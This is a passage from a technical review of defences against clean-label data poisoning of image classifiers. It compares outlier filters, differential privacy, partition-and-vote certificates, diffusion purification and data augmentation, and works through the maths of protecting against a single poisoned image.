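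Attacks that do not depend on closeness are harder to filter. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* reports that existing defences for frozen extractors worked well against feature collision, but Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching still reached success rates of up to about 60%. Geiping and colleagues tried an outlier filter on their gradient-matching poisons and found it little better than chance. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 that random deletion would have caught.

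### What an attacker who expects the filter can do

Deep k-NN relies on the extractor grouping images by class before the victim trains on the poison. Both sets of tests with polytope attacks favoured the filter, because the extractors had been trained on CIFAR-10 images of the same ten classes. On an unfamiliar task, where the classes overlap more in feature space, the filter would probably remove more clean images and miss more poisons. The filter also needs to run before any end-to-end retraining. In the 2018 experiment with end-to-end training, the poisoned frog moved back among the other frogs in feature space during retraining, so a filter applied afterwards would have missed it.

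Aghakhani and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about the filter, but they point out that an attacker who did could add more poisons close to the existing ones, giving each more neighbours with its own label. An attacker limited to one image cannot do this but can choose an outlier as the target, as Shafahi and colleagues recommended. A fish that lies far from other fish and close to some dogs has a large D and a small E, so the condition that guarantees detection may not hold. A poison placed beside that fish could have mostly dogs as neighbours. Outlier targets are probably the filter's main weakness against a single collision, and Peri and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

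The attacker could also stop the collision early, while the poison still has dogs as its nearest neighbours, or add a term to the objective that keeps it near them. Either change would leave a larger gap between poison and target. The resulting drop in the attack's success rate would depend on the victim's head, which the attacker cannot see.

### Filters that look for a group of poisons

Several well-known filters are designed for trigger backdoors, in which many poisons share a pattern. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) take the features of all the images in a class and find the direction in which those features vary most. They score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The victim removes the highest-scoring images and retrains.

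This works when the poisons are numerous enough to determine the direction. If they make up a share ε of the class, and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction, the paper guarantees that the method can separate the groups when the distance between their averages is at least

σ√(6/ε)

For 250 poisons in a class of 5,000, ε is 0.05 and the required distance is about 11σ, but for one poison among 901 images it is about 74σ. The guarantee is conservative, but a direct calculation also gives a large distance. One image contributes about 1/901 of its squared distance to the variance of the class, so it must lie about 30σ away to contribute as much as the ordinary variation among dogs. A collision poison is only about as far from the dogs as a fish image is.

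The victim's training also strengthens the signal in a trigger backdoor, because the network learns to respond to the pattern, whereas a frozen extractor does not change in this way. The spectral filter can fail even when there are many poisons. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisons among 800 images, but for most pairs of classes none of the flagged images were poisons. Zeng and colleagues tried the same scores on feature collision, with 10% of the dog class poisoned. The 100 dogs with the least suspicious scores included 13 poisons, compared with about 10 expected from random selection.

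Activation clustering has the same difficulty with a single poison. The method, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), compresses the features of each class to a few dimensions and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. The poisons in a poisoned class usually form the smaller cluster, while a clean class tends to split into clusters of similar size.

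The algorithm looks for the division that leaves images closest to their cluster's centre. Splitting 900 dog images down the middle brings hundreds of them closer to a centre, while giving the poisoned image its own cluster helps only that image. If the dog images follow a bell curve along a single dimension, isolating the poisoned image is the better division only when it lies at least about 24 standard deviations from their mean. Otherwise it joins one of the two halves.

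Chen and colleagues also suggest retraining without a suspicious cluster and checking whether the new network gives the removed images their original labels. One misclassified image among several hundred would not make a cluster look poisoned. But a linear head is quick to train, so a victim could instead retrain it with one image left out at a time. A head trained without the poison should label it "fish" rather than "dog". At 99.5% accuracy, this test would also flag about nine clean images in the dog-or-fish dataset, few enough to check or discard. The paper does not test this variation.

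### Learning from poisons already found

*SAGE* describes a detector that starts from a few images that an expert has already verified. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, there were 22 of these: two clean images from each class and two poisons. The detector has its own feature extractor, trained on CIFAR-100 to give images of the same class similar features. It scores every other training image x as follows:

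score(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two images' features. The constant τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. The detector removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to two clean images and 0.2 to the other 18. Its score is about 0.86, so the detector removes it.

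On CIFAR-10, the detector found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and the attacks' success rates fell to 5% or less. The detector discarded less than 2% of the training data, although between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean. The results for feature collision are weaker evidence for the defence, because that attack rarely succeeded even without one. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector found only about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this still reduced the success rate from 30% to 10%.

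The two verified poisons come from the same poisoned dataset, so the method is unsuitable for an attack with one image. If the expert has already found the only poison, there is nothing left to detect. If not, every gⱼ and every score is 0, and the detector removes nothing. A single poison is also much harder to find. An expert who checks images in random order needs to check about 200 to find two poisons when 1% of the dataset is poisoned, but about 900 on average to find the only poison among 1,801 images.

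The paper acknowledges a related weakness when an attacker uses many poisons. The attacker could make them less alike, so that the verified ones are little help in finding the rest, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. The paper does not test this or other attacks designed to evade the detector.

### Starting from clean images only

The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs about 30 clean reference images per class and no verified poisons. The victim trains a network on the suspect dataset and computes the features of every image. For each image, the detector takes the features of the clean references from the same class and finds the weighted average that comes closest to the image's own features. The residual is the part of the image's features that this average cannot reproduce.

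A large residual may only mean that a clean photograph is unusual, so the detector looks for a direction in which the residuals of many images in one class are shifted. If the shift is much stronger than in other classes, the detector removes the images that lie furthest along that direction, using the clean references to set the threshold. Across twelve trigger backdoors and three datasets, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean images.

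The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 0.1% of CIFAR-100, or 50 images that shared a trigger. A single poisoned image cannot produce a shift shared by several images. When Yang and colleagues scored images only by the size of their residuals, the detection rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

The default settings would fail on dogs and fish for another reason. The detector scores each class by subtracting the median shift across classes from that class's shift, then dividing by the median distance from that median. It examines only classes that score above 10. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so neither can score above 1, and the detector keeps every image.

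Clean references might still help against a single collision, since an average of real dogs should reproduce the features of a fish poorly. The victim would have to judge each residual separately and accept more false alarms. The references must also be clean. Zeng and colleagues found that one poisoned image among 100 references cut the detection rate of a different filter from 99.95% to 3.11%. Such contamination is unlikely in a one-image attack, because 30 references drawn at random from the 901 images labelled "dog" would include the poison only about 3% of the time.

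### The missing test with one poison

No one appears to have published a test of a detector against an attack that uses only one poisoned image. The smallest number of poisoned images in the experiments described here is five, in the tests of Deep k-NN against the polytope attacks. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test as suitable for attacks that change very few images, but its experiment with gradient matching used a poisoning rate of 1.1%.

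The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could recreate the 1,099 poisons from 2018 and count the labels of each one's nearest neighbours in Inception v3's feature space. Deep k-NN with a small k should remove most of them, because the clean classifier separated dogs from fish well. The experiment would also show how many of the outlying targets the defence failed to protect, which is the more interesting result.

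The poison is easier to find once the victim has noticed a misclassified image. *Delta-Influence* (2024) includes tests of a method called EK-FAC, which starts from one affected test image and estimates how much each training image influenced its classification. A one-image attack also produces an affected image to start from, though these tests used between 125 and 500 poisons. For a collision on a frozen extractor, the victim could rank the training images by their distance from the misclassified one. The poison should be at or near the top of the list, because the 2018 algorithm matched it so closely to its target.

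## Training methods that limit what one image can do

A filter protects the victim only if it finds the poison. Other defences leave the poison in the training set and change how the victim trains, so that no single image can have much effect on the finished classifier. Some have a proof that holds for any poison an attacker could make.

### Differential privacy and one added image

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, so that nobody can learn much about that person by studying the model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) examines how far the same limit protects against poisoning.

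A private training method M adds random noise, so training twice on the same data gives different models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D) ∈ S) + δ

The victim chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more noise.

To apply this to poisoning, let D be the clean dataset, D′ the same dataset with one poison added, and S the set of all models that misclassify the target. If training on D produces a model in S with probability p, training on D′ does so with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. For p = 0.01, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this bound is about 2.7%. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives 2,981%, which doesn't limit the probability at all. Swapping the two datasets and letting S be the set of models that classify the target correctly gives a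 tighter bound at ε = 8, but it is still 99.97%.

The probability p is specific to each target and can be much higher than the average error rate. If clean training misclassifies an unusual fish 20% of the time, the bound at ε = 1 is about 54%. Differential privacy therefore gives the least protection to outliers, which Shafahi and colleagues recommended as targets.

A victim who cares only about poisoning can make the attack less likely to succeed by training several private heads and taking a majority vote. The attacker has to make the poison before the victim draws the noise, so each head resists or fails independently. If each of three heads is wrong with probability at most 2.7%, at least two of them are wrong with probability at most about 0.2%. Releasing several heads would weaken the privacy of the training data, but not the protection against the poison.

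With k poisons, e^(kε) replaces e^ε, and the δ term grows too. At ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the bound is about 55% with four poisons and exceeds 100% with five. Ma and colleagues confirmed that attacks on private linear models become more effective as the attacker alters more records. In a synthetic dataset of 317 points, altering ten had little effect. In a medical dataset of 310 patients, with ε = 0.1, they altered up to 100 records and got the model to classify a group of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. All their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit, so either the protection is better than the proof guarantees or a stronger attack exists.

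### Clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train neural networks privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it calculates a separate gradient for each training image, clips any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits how far one image can move the weights, and the noise hides much of the image's remaining effect.

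*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) gives a reason to expect this to work even when ε is too large for a useful proof. Gradients from poisoned data tend to be much longer than those from clean data and to point in different directions. A feature-collision poison fits this description, at least early in training. For a logistic head, the length of an image's gradient is the probability of the wrong label times the length of its features. If a head gives a poison labeled dog a 99% probability of being a fish and gives an ordinary dog 1%, the poison's gradient is about 99 times as long. Clipping gradients to at most a tenth of the feature length would shorten the poison's gradient by about 90% and leave the ordinary dog's unchanged.

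If the head has enough weights to fit every image, clipping alone would probably only delay the attack, because the poison pushes the weights in the same direction at every step. The noise makes it harder for the head to fit every image exactly. In the 2020 experiments, DP-SGD mitigated targeted attacks that used one poison and made those that used several harder to carry out.

How much accuracy DP-SGD loses depends heavily on whether the victim starts from a pretrained network. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, compared several defences on CIFAR-10. With ε = 1, DP-SGD reached 76.0% accuracy when training from scratch, while ordinary training reached 92.3%. Starting from a pretrained network, DP-SGD reached 93.9%, slightly above the undefended model's 93.5%. In that setting, it also cut the success rate of Bullseye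 Polytope with 500 poisons from 100% to 7%.

The 93.9% may be too optimistic for a head on an unfamiliar task. Hong and colleagues describe the training as fine-tuning and do not say whether the extractor stayed frozen. On Tiny ImageNet, they started from a network pretrained on the same images. If they did this on CIFAR-10 too, the network had little left to learn in private training. They also set δ to 0.05, which adds five percentage points to the bound, so for a target with p = 0.01 it would be 7.7% instead of 2.7%.

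Hong and colleagues criticise differential privacy because its certificate on CIFAR-10 is valid only when the attacker alters a single training image. The certificate therefore covers attacks that use one poisoned image, although this limit is a serious weakness against most other attacks.

Better analysis can strengthen the guarantee without adding noise. The same training method satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses all of these pairs instead of one. It also treats added and removed records separately, because an attacker who can only add images has fewer options than one who can also remove them. Its certificates for DP-SGD are tighter than earlier ones.

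### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit a training image's influence by using it to train only one sub-model of the classifier. Their method, DPA, divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and gives a test image the label that gets the most votes from the sub-models.

Suppose 50 sub-models vote 31 to 19 that the target is a fish. An added image goes into one part and can change only the sub-model trained on it. Even if the poison completely controls that sub-model's vote, the result is at worst 30 to 20, and the target is still labelled a fish. Six added images could produce a 25 to 25 tie, which DPA breaks by a fixed order of the classes. The label is safe against five added images, or six if fish comes earlier in that order.

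Altering an image already in the dataset, as Koh and Liang did, counts as removing one image and adding another. The altered image may go into a different part from the original, so the change can affect two sub-models, and the worst result is 29 to 21.

The proof requires that each image be assigned to a part based only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi used the sum of its pixel values. If the assignment depended on an image's position in a list, inserting one image could shift all the images after it and change every sub-model. Training must also be repeatable, so they sorted the images and fixed the random seeds. The proof places no limits on the poison's appearance or label. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers trigger backdoors, as long as the trigger does not already fool a classifier trained on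 clean data.

The drawback is that each sub-model is trained on little data. With 50 sub-models on CIFAR-10, each trained on about 1,000 images, the sub-models averaged 56.4% accuracy and their combined vote reached 70.2%. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and inserting or deleting up to nine training images could not change it.

Defending against one image requires far fewer parts. If three sub-models agree, one added image can change the vote from 3–0 to 2–1 at most. The owner of the dog-or-fish dataset could train three heads on about 600 images each and have a person check any picture on which they disagree. Five heads that agree would also protect against an altered image, which could change the vote to 3–2 at worst. These heads would probably remain accurate, because Inception v3 already separates dogs from fish well.

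### Voting on pretrained features

Levine and Feizi's second method shows how much good features help. All the sub-models share one feature extractor, trained on the CIFAR-10 images using SimCLR, which needs no labels. Each sub-model is a linear head trained using only the labels in its own part of the data.

| Sub-models | Labelled images per sub-model | Accuracy of the vote, networks trained from scratch | Accuracy of the vote, linear heads on shared features |
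|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 90.9% |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | 89.0% |

This version guarantees protection only against changed labels, because an altered picture could change the shared extractor and, through it, every head. But in frozen-feature training, the extractor is finished before the victim collects any images, so the poison can affect only the head that trains on it, and the general proof applies again. The accuracies in the table come from a SimCLR extractor trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the heads, so an extractor pretrained on other photographs would probably give lower accuracy.

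*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests why combining Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with pretrained features works well. The conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If it is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when its sub-models learn from as few examples as possible. Pretrained features greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

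*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured certified accuracy on CLIP features with training sets of only ten images for each of five classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and provably would still get right under attack. The attacker may replace the chosen training images with anything.

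| Dataset | Method | No poison | One poison | Three poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small images) | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 (bird species) | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% |
| | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% |

LeFCert measures the distance from a test image to each training image, then discards the largest and smallest distances in each class. With three images per class, for example, it could keep only the middle distance and choose the class where that distance is smaller. If a test image lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 from the dogs and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from the fish, the middle distances are 0.3 and 0.9, so the answer is "dog". Replacing one dog image can raise the dog distance to at most 0.7, and replacing one fish image can lower the fish distance to no less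 than 0.8. An attacker who can replace only one image therefore cannot change the answer. LeFCert also compares the test image with CLIP's features for a caption such as "A photo of a dog". An attacker who changes only the training images cannot alter those features.

Each figure in the table is based on only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two percentage points. The results still suggest that a guarantee against one arbitrary poison need not reduce accuracy much when the pretrained features suit the task. LeFCert involves no training and took about two seconds to process all 50 CIFAR-FS test images. But it replaces the usual linear head, and it gives no guarantee when the attacker controls five of the ten images in a class.

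### Newer voting methods

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each image in several sub-models, which improves the certificates. Bagging trains each sub-model on a random sample instead of a fixed part of the data. If each sample consists of 100 random draws from 1,801 images, each image appears in about 5.4% of the samples. Replacing one image can lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 5.4 points and raise another label's share by as much, so it can't overturn a lead of more than about 11 points.

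Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with noise added to the images and labels. Their proof can account for both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the change to each one. On handwritten digits, the advantage of knowing that the changes are small nearly disappeared once the permitted pixel changes, measured as a single vector, reached a length of 2. The method trains thousands of sub-models, including 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment, which takes a lot of computation for whole networks but much less for linear heads.

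Some of the newest results cover different threats. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the sub-models' internals to measure worst-case robustness, but only against changed labels, so it does not apply to a clean-label image. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many poisons an attacker would need to make a language model produce a specific harmful phrase.

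### When the poison is also in the pretraining data

All these guarantees assume the extractor is fixed. If the attacker's image was also in the pretraining data, it may have changed the extractor, and then the proofs no longer apply. Training the head with differential privacy limits the image's effect on that training, but not its earlier effect on the features. In a vote, all 50 heads receive features from the same extractor, so one image could in principle change all 50 votes.

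An attacker realistically could poison the training data of an extractor trained on web images, because Carlini and colleagues could have cheaply bought control of web addresses in large datasets. One image among hundreds of millions would probably have little effect on the extractor, but the proofs do not establish this. The victim would also need a guarantee for the pretraining, or an extractor trained on data that the attacker could not tamper with.

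### Adding noise to the images and removing it

Hong and colleagues' own defence is meant to erase the alteration from the poison. It adds random noise to every training image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noisy images back into realistic ones. The noise masks the faint pattern that causes the collision, and nothing in the diffusion model's training would lead it to restore that pattern. The victim then trains as usual on the cleaned images.

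To get a certificate, the victim repeats the whole process many times with new noise and counts how the resulting models classify the target. If a share q of them agree, with q above one half, the label is safe against any change to the training images whose total length is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. In practice, q is a cautious estimate from a limited number of models. For σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58. Changing every colour value in one CIFAR-10 image by 2 units out of 255 gives a change of length at most 0.43, which is within the limit if the noise uses the same 0 to 1 scale. The classifier would then give the target the same label as if the base image had not been altered.

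The guarantee is weaker for large photographs, because many small changes add up. Changing every value of a 300-by-300 photograph by 2 units produces a change with a length of about 4.1, seven times the limit. The proof would not cover the kind of poison that Shafahi and colleagues made from a dog photograph unless the victim used much more noise. As noise increased over the range tested in the paper, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch fell from 92% to 58%.

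In practice, a single round of denoising and training stopped most attacks at noise levels too low for a useful proof. With a pretrained network, 500 poisons and noise of σ = 0.1, the success rate of feature collision on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.8% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still had a 100% success rate with the same amount of noise, but its success rate fell to between 10% and 15% at σ = 0.25.

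Hong and colleagues also repeated the 2021 benchmark's test on a frozen extractor, with 25 poisons. At σ = 0.5, the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 100% to 10% and that of feature collision from 13% to 8%. Accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 56%. They did not test weaker noise in this setting, so it is unclear whether a victim with a frozen extractor could get similar protection while losing less accuracy.

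### Defences with no proof

Generative models such as PureGen (2024) and *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) can also purify images, though without a certificate. *PUREVQ-GAN* encodes each image with a limited set of learned codes, then rebuilds it from them. Mapping the image to the nearest codes tends to remove small pixel changes, much as saving an 8-bit file erased the changes in the 2017 attack. The paper reports attack success rates between 0% and 1.64% and clean accuracy between 91% and 95%. The method is 50 times faster than purification with diffusion models.

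Strong data augmentation is simpler still. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so the victim might train on a picture that is 70% poison and 30% some other image. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. With either method, the head rarely trains on the poison exactly as the attacker made it. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) found in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that these methods greatly weakened attacks, including ones designed with the defence in mind. Against a trigger backdoor, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9%. Even ordinary flips and crops weakened Convex Polytope in the 2021 benchmark.

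A victim who uses a frozen feature extractor has to mix the images before extracting their features. Many prefer to compute the features once and store them, which saves time but rules out this augmentation.

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). The victim makes new poisons in every minibatch and trains the network to classify the affected images correctly. Hong and colleagues warn that this may prepare the network only for the kind of attack used in training. The method also seems poorly suited to frozen extractors, because the head alone can hardly separate a poison from a target with almost the same features.

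Hong and colleagues instead tested ordinary adversarial training alongside other defences, including FrieNDs, which adds noise chosen to do little harm to accuracy, and run-off election, a successor to DPA. Each attack used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Pretrained network: accuracy | Success of Bullseye Polytope | From scratch: accuracy | Success of gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
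| None | 93.5% | 100% | 92.3% | 65% |
| DP-SGD | 93.9% | 7% | 76.0% | 4% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 96% | 66.5% | 2% |
| FrieNDs | 90.2% | 10% | 87.6% | 8% |
| Run-off election | not tested | not tested | 70.2% | 10% |
| Diffusion denoising (σ = 0.1) | 93.3% | 0% | 86.5% | 9% |

### Choosing between a proof and a good test result

The main risk of relying on experiments is that a defense that stops one attack may fail against another. Adversarial training stopped gradient matching almost completely but did almost nothing against Bullseye Polytope, so a victim who had tested only gradient matching would have had no warning of the failure. Hong and colleagues suspect that it failed because the poisons were already adversarial examples and the training added little to them.

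Purification could fail in a similar way against an attacker who knows about it. If the purifier is public and always gives the same output for the same image, the attacker can treat the purifier and the extractor as one network and search for an image that still collides with the target after purification. Random noise makes this harder but not necessarily impossible.

A proof removes this uncertainty, but only for the attacker it covers, and it can greatly understate how well the method protects. Hong and colleagues found that existing attacks failed even when the changes were too large for their method to certify anything. They think that either stronger attacks are possible or the proof is too loose. A victim who trains from scratch and requires a proof may lose 20 percentage points of accuracy to stop attacks that a method that loses less accuracy would also have stopped.

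The case for a provable defense is stronger when the victim trains only a linear head on a frozen extractor. Extra heads take little compute to train, good features keep them accurate on small parts of the data, and protection against one image requires only a few heads. The victim can also purify the images first and keep the guarantee if a fixed purifier processes each image separately, because one added image still affects only one head. Running Deep k-NN on the whole dataset first would break the guarantee because it compares images with one another, so a single poison could cause it to delete clean images from several parts and change more than one vote.
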